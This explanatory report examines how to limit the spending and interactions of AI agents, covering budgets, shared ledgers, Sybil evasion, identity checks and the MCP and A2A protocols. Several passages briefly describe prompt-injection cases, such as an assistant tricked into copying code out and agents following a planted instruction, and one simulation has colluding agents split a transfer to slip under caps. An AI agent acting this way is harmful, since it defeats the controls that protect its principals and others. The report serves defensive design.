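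The simplest remedy is to put only $200 in the wallet. The balance then serves as the cap, and the blockchain keeps the running total, since nobody can spend the same token twice. Prepaid credit with a model provider works similarly. Once an OpenAI customer's credit runs out, requests fail. With a prepaid balance, nobody has to track the total separately, as long as nothing refills the balance automatically. But a stablecoin transfer is generally final, so the principal can't count on a bank to recover money the agent has misspent.

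### Harm that costs nothing

A working cap limits how much money one principal can lose through one channel. Someone whose agent has a $50 limit at a model provider and a $200 prepaid card can lose about $250, plus any charges that get through because of delays in enforcing the limits. Each limit covers only its own channel, so the principal has to add them up. A cap on an API key also limits what a thief can spend if the key is stolen. Mandiant reports that one criminal group has been stealing credentials for AI services.

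Caps are weaker against people who want to evade them. Mandiant describes attackers who use automated registration and pooled accounts to get around billing limits on commercial AI platforms. Separate caps also do not limit what honest users' agents do as a group. For example, 5,000 shoppers with $200 each can bring $1 million of demand to one product in the same minute.

How far a cap restrains an agent's behaviour depends on the price of each action:

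number of actions ≤ cap ÷ cost per action

A $1,000 cap would have stopped the accounting agent after about 300 calls at $3.33 each. The same cap would allow a million messages at a tenth of a cent each, and it would not limit free actions, which can also do great damage. The accounting agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, and the disruption to live transactions came on top of the $50,000. In a test that Pogorelec describes, Mandiant's staff tricked a company's internal AI assistant into copying sensitive code to an outside account. The assistant used its legitimate permissions, and the copying would have added almost nothing to a bill.

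In an intrusion that Mandiant investigated, the effects of a cheap action also spread. An AI coding assistant recommended a software package that an attacker had poisoned, and a developer accepted it, which gave the attacker a way in. The attacker then released a self-copying program that reached about 100 of the company's code repositories. A spending cap on the assistant would not have affected the copying.

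The headphone sellers have a similar problem. When a pricing agent cuts the price from $200 to $150, the seller gives up $50 on every pair it would have sold anyway, but no payment leaves its account. The only expense is a couple of model requests. To contain a price war, the seller has to limit the price itself, for example with a floor of $170 or a maximum of three changes a day.

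## Do limits on each agent limit the whole population?

A limit on each agent also limits the group, but the group's limit rises with every agent that joins. If N agents each have a cap of k, then:

total ≤ N × k

With a cap of $50,000 per order, 50 agents can order $2.5 million of goods in one round. The total can grow too large because many agents that each stay within the cap order at once, or because somebody creates more agents.

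### Fifty buyers and one price alert

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates a group of obedient agents. In its example, a company runs 50 purchasing agents, one for each product line. Each agent may order up to $50,000 of goods at a time, and a rate limit restricts how often it orders. The company can tolerate $250,000 a day in unrecoverable losses. On average it can recover 75 percent of what it spends, for example through cancellations, so a typical $15,000 order puts $3,750 at risk.

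The simulated day has 1,000 steps. In each of the 950 calm steps, each agent has a 0.05 percent chance of proposing a purchase. An alert about a supplier's prices then makes buying attractive to all 50 agents, and the chance rises to 5 percent for 50 steps. On average, this produces about 24 proposed purchases in the calm steps and 125 in the busy ones.

Every purchase passed the agent's own limits, yet the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs. The researchers then changed the number of agents but kept the tolerance at $250,000:

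| Agents | Average loss with individual limits | Average loss with a shared ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 times the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times the tolerance | About 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 times |

A company with 1,000 purchasing agents could probably bear larger losses, so the figure of 48 partly reflects the fixed tolerance. But the individual limits did not depend on the number of agents, and losses grew almost exactly in proportion to that number.

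### Reserving before buying

The shared ledger keeps a running total for the whole company. The software that runs the agents checks each order against it before the order goes out:

1. It looks up a charge for the order. The charge estimates the unrecoverable loss and is high enough to cover 95 percent of cases. In the simulation, it is 52 percent of the price.
2. It adds the charge to the existing totals for the agent, the agent's workflow and the company.
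3. If any total would exceed its budget, it refuses the order. Otherwise it reserves the charge in all three at once, so no other agent can claim the same money.
4. When the order goes through, the reservation becomes final. If the order falls through, the software releases the money.

A $15,000 order uses $7,800 of the budget, so $250,000 covers about 32 such orders. Together, those orders lose about $120,000 on average, so losses under the ledger settled near 0.48 times the tolerance. The reservation also prevents an error that AP2's budgets can allow, in which a verifier checks two simultaneous payments against the same outdated total.

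The company could avoid a shared ledger by giving each agent an equal share of the $250,000, which is $5,000. But at 52 cents on the dollar, that covers a purchase of about $9,600, less than the typical order. Agents with nothing to buy would leave their shares unused.

The researchers also had colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to pass the individual limits. Those limits let the whole transfer through, and losses reached 3.9 times the tolerance. The ledger let through only $459,000, however finely the agents split the transfer, because ten $5,000 orders use as much of the budget as one $50,000 order. The $459,000 would still take up about $239,000 of the budget and leave very little for honest agents. When the researchers also limited each participant to 5 percent of the budget, the colluders moved only $200,000.

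A circuit breaker that stopped all purchases once losses reached the tolerance did worse than the ledger. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when the breaker received loss data instantly, and at 2.2 times when the data arrived 50 steps late. The rush lasted only 50 steps, so by the time of the late halt the company had already made purchases it couldn't fully undo, and the breaker reduced losses little compared with having none.

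### The purchases it refused

The ledger kept losses down by refusing most of the purchases in the rush. It let through all the routine purchases before the alert, but only 14 percent of those the alert prompted. The other 86 percent made sense to the agents that proposed them, and some might have been good for the company. The ledger cannot pick out the best ones because it admits purchases in the order they arrive, as long as they fit within the limit.

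Once the budget was gone, routine purchases also had to wait for the next period. Letting a separate approver authorise up to 50 purchases per period brought activity after the rush back to 93 percent and added $75,000 of approved exposure. Doubling the budget also let more purchases through, but losses then exceeded the tolerance in up to a third of runs.

The ledger's main weakness is that it depends on setting the right charge for each purchase. With charges at half their proper level, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32 percent of runs, even though the ledger's total never went over budget. Charges at four times the proper level let through only 5 percent of the proposed value, but a company would notice that mistake quickly.

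Correlated losses are harder to price. An event that makes every agent buy may also make the purchases harder to cancel or resell. In one test, the company could recover less of its spending during a buying rush, so the average loss on each dollar rose from 25 cents to 75, but the ledger still charged 52 cents. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59 percent of runs. Raising the charges during the rush helped only if the ledger reacted almost at once. With a delay of five steps, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39 percent of runs, and a delay of ten steps was as bad as no reaction.

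The simulation assumes that a shared signal makes agents act alike. To test this, the researchers analysed 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks. When someone planted a malicious instruction in a resource shared by many agents, an average of 84 percent of them took the same outside action, even though they were working on different tasks. This supports the assumption well, but the benchmarks are test environments. The sizes of the losses in the simulation also come from invented parameters.

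The ledger also depends on the company owning all 50 agents, which lets its software refuse any of them. A marketplace could keep a ledger of its own orders, but nobody could keep one for every shop where the headphone shoppers' agents might buy. Outside a single company or marketplace, the remaining option is to limit each agent or account, which works only if people can't easily create more.

### One party, many identities

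In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur of Microsoft Research showed how hard it is to stop one party from posing as many. In a Sybil attack, one party uses several identities to gain influence over a system that counts each one separately. Sybil evasion is the use of the same method to escape a per-identity limit.

Suppose a server can identify strangers only by the messages they send. To check that newcomers are separate parties, it can give each one a task that a single party couldn't do twice in the time allowed, such as a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for ten seconds. But a party with 1,000 times the computing power can solve 1,000 puzzles in that time and pass as 1,000 newcomers. If the server tests newcomers at different times, even an ordinary computer can pass repeatedly under new names.

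The server could instead accept anyone whom enough existing members vouch for. Suppose three members are enough. A party that controls three identities can then admit as many more as it likes. An attacker with the resources for only one identity can also gain several by presenting a different one to each group of three members at a different time. With 300 honest members, it can gain 300 / 3 = 100 identities.

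These methods would work if all parties had nearly equal resources, if everyone tested all identities at the same moment, and if the number of parties required to vouch for an identity exceeded the number of dishonest parties. Douceur considered such conditions unrealistic in a large system. They are especially unrealistic for AI agents, because their principals' computing resources may range from a phone to a rented data centre.

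The alternative is an authority that everyone trusts to issue identities. Some systems rely on one implicitly. A limit per internet address, for example, depends on the organisations that hand out addresses, and Douceur warned that a seemingly unrelated change in how they do so could undermine the limit. Levine, Shields and Margolin's *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no way for the authority to ensure that each party gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check people by hand or in person. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

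### What it costs to get around a cap

Without such an authority, a per-agent cap can still deter evasion if identities are expensive enough. A principal who wants X requests under a cap of k per identity needs X / k identities, rounded up. If each identity costs c, then:

cost of evasion = c × X / k

If a principal wants to make 10,000 requests and each identity is capped at 100, it needs 100 identities. At 10 cents each, they cost $10. If each request is worth one cent to the principal, all 10,000 are worth $100, and evading the cap leaves a profit of $90. An identity would have to cost more than $1 to make evasion unprofitable.

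Halving the cap from 100 requests to 50 raises the cost of evasion only from $10 to $20, and it shuts out an honest user who needs 80 requests. The cost per request also falls when identities are reused. If the cap resets every day and identities last for 30 days, $10 buys 300,000 requests under the original cap.

Ten cents is a realistic price for part of an online identity. Many websites send a code by text message to verify a new account, and people sell these verifications in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks their prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* gives some of the averages, from which it is easy to work out the cost of 100 verifications:

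| Platform | Average price of one verification | Price of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Shopify | $0.08 | $8 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 | $10 |
| Amazon | $0.12 | $12 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | $89 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | $102 |

These are prices for human accounts, and a buyer may face other costs, such as getting past the platform's fraud checks. But one phone number can serve several accounts, which makes each account cheaper. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, calculated this effect for Google accounts using prices from 2013 and 2014. Verifying an account with its own code cost 14 cents, while a SIM card that could serve five accounts cost between 14 and 42 cents. Each account also needed an email address and a solved puzzle, which together cost about half a cent. At the lower SIM price, 100 accounts would cost $3.37, compared with $14.57 using a separate code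 for each. Depending on the SIM price, an estimate that assumes one code per account is 1.6 to 4.3 times the cost with shared SIM cards.

The calculation implies that raising the price of a code would not make identities more expensive for someone who shares SIM cards among many accounts, though an honest person with one account would pay the full increase. A limit on accounts per phone number would target sharing more directly. At the higher SIM price, a limit of three would remove the advantage of sharing, while at the lower price the limit would have to be one. Such limits would also burden some people who have good reasons to keep several accounts on one number, which Maleki and colleagues left out of their model.

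*Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, in which each new agent has very little influence until it earns a reputation. The paper acknowledges that creating another agent costs close to nothing and that thousands of new ones could still outweigh the trusted members. It recommends also limiting identity creation, charging operators registration fees and searching for suspicious patterns.

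### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, had none of these defences. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the site's entire database was open to anyone. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but the database listed about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. Registration had no rate limit, so a simple program could create millions of agents. The site also had no way to check whether an "agent" was AI or a person with a script.

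The average of 88 agents per owner does not show how many a typical owner has. Huamani (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that the Wiz researcher Gal Nagli had one AI agent register 1 million accounts. Nagli had earlier put the number at 500,000, according to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*. If the total of 1.5 million included between 500,000 and 1 million of these accounts, the remaining agents average between 29 and 59 per owner. The number of people is also uncertain, because one person could have signed up as several owners.

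Moltbook, which Meta agreed to buy in March 2026 (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026), is good evidence of how easily people can create identities. It doesn't show that people create agents to evade limits, because the site didn't limit registration. But if it had allowed each agent ten posts a day, Nagli's million accounts could together have made 10 million posts a day.

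### When many agents are legitimate

A principal may have good reasons to run many agents. A travel-planning agent might start one sub-agent to look for flights and another to look for hotels, and give them separate identities so that the logs show which one did what. Using separate identities becomes evasion if the principal claims extra allowances with them while hiding that they all belong to the same principal.

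A platform can avoid the problem by applying its limit to the principal. The flight and hotel agents then share one allowance, and starting a third sub-agent doesn't increase it. OpenAI and Anthropic already count an organisation's model requests together. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) also proposes making an agent that delegates a task liable for what the sub-agent does, and recording the delegation in the audit trail. Each sub-agent would have to qualify for the task on its own, so a trusted agent couldn't pass its privileges to an untested one. Baxi has worked out the design mathematically but hasn't tested it.

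Counting by principal can be unfair to an intermediary, such as a marketing agency whose 200 clients must share one allowance. The platform could give each client a separate allowance, but it would need to know who they are. It could also sell the agency a larger allowance, but the limit would then depend on how much the agency is willing to pay.

### Tying an agent to a verified principal

A platform can count by principal only if it knows which agents belong to whom. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes that every agent's identity trace back to a person or company that has passed a know-your-customer check, the identity check that banks carry out. One person can own several companies, but setting up a company costs far more than 10 cents.

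How much privacy people lose depends on who runs the check and what they keep. The proposal uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove they passed a check without revealing their documents. Identity checks on today's web often reveal more. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites research finding that, in US states that require websites to verify ages, one company serves more than 60 percent of the sites that do so. That company often asks for face photos, government IDs and the name of the site a person wants to visit. Mandatory checks would also exclude people who have no accepted documents or can't safely reveal who they are.

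*Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of its Muse agent's requests around 12 October 2026, but that few requests carry the signature so far. A signature can help a shop tell a real Muse agent from an impostor, but it doesn't necessarily help the shop tell one Muse user from another. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for signed requests, leaves the end user out of its scope. If a shop applied one cap to all the requests that Meta signed, more than 10 million Muse accounts would have to share it.

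*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) concludes that no current standard guarantees that two agents belong to different parties. Reid and colleagues likewise list identity standards for agents as part of the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

### Proof of personhood

A platform may not need to know who a principal is if it can be sure that each person gets only a few identities. Porcelli describes how this could work with the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer by December 2026:

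1. The wallet proves to an issuer that its owner holds a government identity record.
2. The issuer signs up to k tokens for the owner without seeing them, so it can't recognise them later.
3. The owner's browser or agent spends one token to open a session at a website.
4. The website learns that a person vouches for the visitor, but not who that person is.

An agent can use these tokens within its owner's quota. Porcelli's design counts the people who vouch for the software, so copying an agent brings no extra tokens. This answers the objection in *Toward Web 4.0* that proof of personhood doesn't carry over to agents because anyone can copy software at almost no cost.

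If a website accepts three issuers and each gives a person five tokens per period, one person can appear there as at most 15 visitors. The 100 identities in the earlier example would take at least seven people.

Today's wallets can't enforce this limit. A user can hold several pseudonyms with the same issuer, or delete one and create another, and collect a new batch of tokens each time. Even with better wallets, people could rent out their tokens, as happened with the keys of Idena, an earlier system that used timed tests to identify humans. Anyone could then get another identity by paying the going rent.

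*Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) instead requires a person to solve a new challenge for each identity in every period, so the labour needed grows in proportion to the number of identities. The calculation assumes that software almost never solves the challenges. That assumption is risky. Porcelli cites a program that passes every challenge in version 2 of Google's reCAPTCHA with no more attempts than a person needs.

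Of these designs, Porcelli's reveals the least to websites, but a government that runs an issuer, or obtains its records, can find out who holds tokens and how often they renew them. It can also cut somebody off by cancelling their identity record. People without a suitable wallet can't take part, and the system protects only the websites that join. World verifies people without relying on government records, but it requires them to let a private operator scan their irises. By its own count, it has verified about 18 million people.

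### Deposits

A platform can also ask for a deposit for each identity and keep the deposit if the owner breaks the rules. Baxi suggests several versions, including deposits of computing credit and payments held back until a task passes its checks, but leaves the details for later work.

A refundable deposit is a weaker deterrent than its size suggests. With a deposit of $10, the principal who needs 100 identities has to put up $1,000. If the platform returns it after a month, the real cost is the lost interest, or about $4 at 5 percent a year. The deposit deters evasion only if the platform has a reasonable chance of catching it:

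expected cost = lost interest + chance of detection × total deposit

A 5 percent chance of losing the whole deposit isn't enough to deter evasion worth $100, because the expected cost is $54. At a 10 percent chance, the expected cost rises to $104, and evasion no longer pays.

Deposits can protect privacy well, since the platform needs money but not a name. But they exclude people who can't afford them, particularly if an agent has to leave $10 at each of 20 shops before it can compare prices. The deposit also has to apply to each identity. If one deposit covers an account that can hold many identities, the cost per identity falls, as it does with shared SIM cards.

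### Looking for linked accounts

The remaining option is to let people create identities freely and look for signs that several have the same owner, such as a shared phone number, payment card or network address. The Google study that Maleki and colleagues used for their prices found that 58 percent of abusive accounts were in clusters of five or more sharing a phone number. Accounts that share a number are cheaper but easier to find.

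Google's experience suggests that detection can raise the price of an identity. Sellers had relied heavily on free internet phone numbers, and the market price of verified accounts had dropped by 30 to 40 percent. The price recovered after Google penalised registrations from the phone services that abusers used most. Maleki and colleagues caution that the timing doesn't establish the cause.

Detection needs no new documents and can cover everyone on a platform, but the platform has to collect and keep information about all its users. A platform can't see accounts elsewhere unless companies pool their records, which would reduce privacy further. Honest people also share phone numbers and network addresses. Porcelli notes that websites already challenge users more often if they share an address, especially if they use the anonymity network Tor.

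Similar behaviour is weak evidence that agents have the same owner. Mohammadi's analysis found that agents working on different tasks often respond to the same input in the same way, so when a price drops, thousands of unrelated shoppers' agents could look as if one person owned them. A platform that suspects several accounts have the same owner could make them share one allowance while it investigates, instead of banning them. If the suspicion were wrong, some honest shoppers would be slowed down but not shut out.

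## Can interaction limits in agent protocols be enforced?

Agents built by different companies communicate through the same few protocols, so a limit written into a protocol could reach agents that no single company controls, but it is hard to make them obey it. AP2 prohibits an agent from presenting one mandate to several shops but relies on the agent to comply, and many of the limits in MCP and A2A also rely on the agent's compliance.

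In protocol specifications, "must" marks a requirement, "should" marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, and "may" marks an option. Even a "must" only defines what software has to do to comply with the standard, and anyone can still run software that doesn't comply.

### The limits in MCP and A2A

MCP's current version came out on 28 July 2026. A client on the agent's side requests tools, and a server runs them. Two parts of the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and *Cancellation* (2026), contain most of the limits. An optional extension for long jobs, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, adds a few more.

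| Limit | MCP's rule | Mandatory? | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of tool calls | Servers must limit it | Yes, but without a number | Tool-call messages have no field for a quota, so the client can't read the limit in advance |
| Timeouts | Senders should set one for every request, with a maximum that progress reports can't extend | No | The server sees a dropped connection, not the timeout behind it |
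| Cancelling a request | Over the web, a server must treat a disconnection as a cancellation, and should then stop work | Partly | The client can't see whether the work stopped |
| Cancelling a long task | The server must acknowledge the request but needn't stop | Only the acknowledgement | The client can ask for the task's status, which the server itself reports |
| Polling a long task | The client should wait for the interval the server suggests | No | The server can time the polls and refuse early ones |
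| Human approval | A person should be able to refuse any tool call | No | The call doesn't show whether a person saw it |
| Number of turns, depth of delegation | None | No | Nothing |

The rule on tool calls sets no specific maximum, so a server that allowed a million calls a second would satisfy it. The advisory polling rule is easier to enforce because the server chooses the interval and can time the requests. In the extension's example, the server suggests an interval of 5 seconds, and it can refuse a client that polls every second.

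The weak rules on cancellation matter for any pause, because work may already be under way when the pause begins. If a shopper's agent cancels an order while the shop's server is processing it, the server may complete the order anyway, so the agent has to find out whether the order went through before it tries another shop.

A2A also lets an agent cancel a task it has given to another. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* says that the first agent should then expect no more updates, if the other agent supports cancellation. But the updates can stop while the work continues. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent using version 1.0 can mark a task as rejected, so an overloaded agent can turn work away. A2A doesn't set common limits on message rate, number of turns or depth of delegation, and each operator chooses its own.

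Some published descriptions of MCP are out of date. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes clients and servers as keeping a session open, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of protocol-level sessions among the July revisions. A server that used to count calls per session now has to count by something else, such as the credential sent with each request. The protocol also advises clients to give the name of their software, but they can leave it out or give any name they like.

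### Counting turns and hand-offs

Without a cap on delegation, a single task can spread to a great many agents. If each agent hands work to b others, and the chain may be d steps deep, then:

agents recruited = b + b² + ... + bᵈ

With five hand-offs per agent and a depth of three, one task reaches 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 agents. A depth of two would limit the number to 30.

Internet packets have a limit like this. Each packet carries a counter, each router that handles the packet subtracts one, and the router that brings the counter to zero discards the packet. The sender can't get around the limit because the routers do the subtracting. In a chain of agents, however, each agent that passes on a task writes the next message itself. An agent at the end of the chain could set the counter back to three and recruit another 155 agents.

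The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already has a feature that could support a turn limit between one client and one server. When a tool needs more information, the server asks for it, and the client repeats the call with the answer. The server can attach a string to its request that the client must return unchanged. MCP's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires servers to protect this string against tampering if it affects important decisions. A server could store the number of rounds in the string and stop after five.

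The client couldn't change a 4 to a 1, but it could resend the string from round one. According to the specification, its protections don't guarantee that a client uses each string only once. The server would have to keep a record of the strings it had already accepted, much as somebody has to keep the running total for an AP2 budget.

For now, a server may keep requesting information until it has what it needs. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, developers can configure the official Ruby library to answer these requests and repeat the call automatically. A faulty server that never accepted the answer could keep the client repeating the call until some other limit stopped it.

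A counter that followed a task across several companies would need a signature that every later server could verify. An agent could still drop the counter and present the task as new, so servers would also have to refuse tasks without a counter. MCP's July version documents a way to pass along trace identifiers, which link the requests belonging to one job. These would help reconstruct what agents did if they passed the identifiers along faithfully, but an agent could hide a hand-off by starting a new trace.

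### What comparisons of the protocols found

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP and A2A with two less common protocols, Agora and ANP. Agents using Agora negotiate their own message formats, while ANP connects agents across a decentralised network with cryptographic identities. The researchers, from the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard, scored 12 weaknesses by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from one to three. One was the lack of rate limits, quotas or backpressure (a signal from an overloaded receiver that makes senders slow down).

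The researchers expected the consequences to differ by protocol. A flood of A2A messages could stop agents from coordinating, because the protocol allows unlimited queues. MCP agents could still get stuck in loops, but the researchers expected a sandbox, which isolates a tool from the rest of the computer, to confine the damage to one server. Agora's improvised routines could cause unexpected costs and delays. They expected ANP to slow down but not collapse.

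The assessment of MCP seems optimistic, because a sandbox limits what a tool can reach on its own computer but doesn't stop an agent in a loop from calling 20 other companies' servers. But calling MCP's rate limits "missing" is too strong, since Model Context Protocol (2025) already required servers to limit tool calls. The researchers based all the ratings on their reading of the protocols' designs, because there were few public deployments to study.

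Limits also need institutions to enforce them, and the protocols offer little support for these. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, scored five protocols on six functions that a group of agents would need to govern itself, such as admitting and removing members, voting, and referring decisions to a person. Out of 12 possible points, ANP scored none, and MCP and A2A scored one each. ERC-8004, a set of agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, and IBM's ACP scored two each.

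The study didn't score rate limits, because it treats resource allocation as an outcome of governance, but the gaps it found affect those limits. Neither MCP nor A2A has a standard message that a group of companies could use to expel an agent that ignored their limits, or to ask a person to decide. A2A's extension system could carry such messages, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed any after more than six months. MCP's only point, for partial support of audits, was based partly on sessions, which the July version removed.

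### If the operator deletes the limit

Suppose an agent's software limits it to 60 tool calls a minute, and its operator (the person or company running it) removes that limit. The agent is then restrained only if someone else also applies a limit.

Operators could delete a default limit in the official software libraries, but it would still restrain the many agents whose operators never change it. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month across its main libraries, although this overstates the number of developers because automated systems download the same library repeatedly. Defaults can also fail when developers are careless. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK*, a cancelled tool stops because its code checks for a cancellation before each of 100 steps. If a developer leaves out the check, the tool runs to the end.

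A server can enforce a limit regardless of the agent's settings if it counts the calls itself. Splunk's *MCP Server rate limiting* describes a limit for the whole server and separate limits for each tool, which only an administrator can change. The software company Progress counts each client's calls separately by default, according to *Rate limiting in OpenEdge MCP Server* (2026). If such a server allows 60 calls a minute, the agent can't make more than 60 calls to it, but it can call other servers, and none of them counts the total. The operator could also create more clients, which is another case of Sybil evasion.

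A gateway can count the total if all of the agent's calls have to pass through it. MCP's July version makes this easier by requiring each request sent over the web to give its method, and the name of any tool it calls, in a header. The gateway can then count calls to a tool without opening the message. An operator could try to cheat by naming a cheap tool in the header and an expensive one in the message, so the Agentic AI Foundation advises rejecting requests in which the header and message differ.

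A company can configure its network so that its agents can reach outside tools only through a gateway that limits their interactions. If an employee deletes the limit in one agent, the gateway's limit still applies. This protects well against careless staff and faulty agents. It doesn't protect outsiders if the company itself wants to remove the limit, because the company also controls the gateway.

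Certification might reassure those outsiders, but the existing tests are for libraries. The Model Context Protocol project reports a 100 percent pass rate for its official Ruby library, and A2A has a testing kit. An operator could build an agent on a library that passed every test, then remove the limit. Certifying a running agent would require repeated inspections, or logs that the operator couldn't edit.

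A contract can't stop an agent from exceeding its call limit, but it can let the marketplace penalize the operator. A marketplace that records 200 calls a minute from an agent with a contractual limit of 60 can suspend or fine the operator. This deters identifiable operators who want to keep trading there, but does little against those who can return under a new name.

A determined operator can bypass any limit except one that someone else enforces, at the server or at a gateway the operator doesn't control. The other methods may still help a lot, since much of the trouble comes from bugs and from people who never considered the limit.

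### Rules posted on a website

Many agents use ordinary web pages instead of MCP or A2A, and they have no standard way to find out what a site allows. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small file, agent-permissions.json, in which a website lists its rules for agents. One example lets an agent click a "Post" button at most 10 times in an hour. Other rules can restrict the time of day, cap simultaneous actions or require a person's confirmation.

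The software that operates the agent's browser reads the file and checks each click before making it, so a rule like this works even if the language model misunderstands it. Sites can also write broader rules in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending users direct messages. The model has to interpret those, and a malicious site could hide instructions to the model in them.

The file specifies a numerical limit, which MCP's rule does not. Like other per-agent limits, however, it doesn't cap the group's total. Marro and colleagues deliberately left out enforcement because many small sites couldn't afford it. They expect developers to comply so that sites won't block their agents, and they argue that sites could then concentrate on blocking the agents that break the rules. An operator who deletes the check loses nothing until a site notices that the agent has exceeded the limit.

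The model for this proposal is robots.txt, a text file that websites have used since 1994 to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Marro and colleagues note that the major search engines have consistently followed it, while web-scraping companies often ignore it. They attribute this to incentives, since search engines and websites both benefit when people can find the sites, but scraping companies want as much data as they can get. Some sites also use robots.txt to request a delay between visits, but not every crawler supports this.

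Recent measurements of whether bots obey website rules are discouraging. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, changed the robots.txt rules on their institution's websites and tracked 130 self-identified bots and many anonymous ones for 40 days. Bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked robots.txt at all. One institution's sites may not represent the whole web, but a limit low enough to slow a rush of agents would be a strict rule, the kind that bots in this study were more likely to break.

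### How TCP got senders to slow down

The internet has had one great success with a rule that nobody enforced. TCP, the protocol that has carried most internet traffic for decades, divides data into packets and resends any that go missing. In October 1986, in the first of a series of congestion collapses, the data rate between two sites about 400 yards apart in Berkeley, California, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Overloaded links delayed or dropped packets, senders sent them again, and the copies added to the overload, as in a retry storm.

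Van Jacobson described a remedy in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988). Each sender keeps a window, which is the number of packets it may have in transit at once, and adjusts it by two rules:

- If packets are getting through, add one packet to the window per round trip.
- If a packet goes missing, halve the window.

Engineers call this additive increase and multiplicative decrease. Suppose senders A and B share a link that can carry 100 packets per round trip, and both lose a packet whenever it fills up. A starts with a window of 70 packets and B with one of 30. After the loss, both halve their windows, to 35 and 15, which leaves the link half empty. Each then adds one packet per round trip, so the link is full again after 25 round trips, with 60 packets from A and 40 from B. The gap between their windows halves with each loss, even though neither sender has any information about the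 other.

The same arithmetic shows what B could gain by never slowing down:

| When the link fills | A and B if both obey | A and B if only A obeys |
|---|---|---|
| First time | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 |
| Second time | 60 and 40 | 52.5 and 47.5 |
| Third time | 55 and 45 | 39 and 61 |
| Fourth time | 52.5 and 47.5 | 30 and 70 |

If every sender behaved like B, the collapses would return. Most senders obeyed anyway.

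### Would agents slow down too?

TCP's congestion control succeeded partly because few people had to decide whether to use it. Berkeley Unix, whose network code many computer makers copied, included Jacobson's changes from 1988. Programs used whatever TCP the operating system provided, so developers got congestion control without asking for it, and removing it meant altering the operating system. A 1989 standard required the method, but the software was already spreading by then.

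Consumer agents such as Muse and Dots resemble this case. Their users can't edit the underlying software, so a decision by Meta or OpenAI could reach millions of agents. Companies that run their own agents, by contrast, can change a library setting in one line of code, and a coding agent can write that line for them.

TCP senders could also detect congestion without trusting a message from anyone else, because a missing packet usually meant the network was congested. A refused request gives an agent similar information about a busy server. But the headphone sellers' pricing agents get no such signal during a price war, because all their requests succeed, including price changes.

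An agent's principal also has a stronger reason to remove the limit than a TCP sender does, because an agent that slows down may miss the last pair of headphones, while a TCP sender that slows down finishes its transfer a little later. When a server is overloaded, the agent's incentives are closer to the TCP sender's, because repeated failed requests waste its tokens and don't get it the headphones any sooner.

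Web browsers got more than their fair share under TCP without breaking its rules. TCP sets a window for each connection rather than each user, so browsers began opening several connections at once. A browser with four connections gets about four-fifths of a link it shares with a program using one. The internet kept working because each connection still slowed down when it lost packets.

A rule that makes agents slow down when a server refuses a call is more robust to growth in the number of agents than a fixed cap on each agent. Under a fixed cap, the total call rate grows with every agent that joins. If every agent instead halves its rate after a refusal, and the refusals reach them all, the total halves however many agents there are. However, the total also climbs back faster with more agents, since each adds its own increase, so an overloaded server would have to refuse calls more often.

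## Why did internet operators switch off route flap damping?

TCP's rule works only if senders follow it. In the 1990s, network operators tried a form of damping that did not need the sender's cooperation. Each network kept a penalty score for each route its neighbours announced and ignored any route that changed too often. The method spread widely, but in 2006 a working group of operators advised against it because it was cutting off sites that had done nothing wrong.

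### Routes that come and go

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. A network announces a block of addresses, called a prefix, to its neighbours. Each neighbour adds itself to the route and passes the announcement on, so each announcement lists the networks that traffic would cross. A network that can no longer reach the prefix sends a withdrawal, and its neighbours look for another route to announce.

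A route flaps when it repeatedly disappears and returns, for example because of a faulty line. In the early 1990s, every router that carried the full routing table had to process every flap. The load sometimes crashed routers, as Smith and Panigl (2006) recall in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping*. When a router crashed, its own routes disappeared too, which gave the remaining routers more to process. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan, 1998), the standard for damping, warned that such crashes could keep causing more crashes, and reported that this had already happened.

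### The penalty and its half-life

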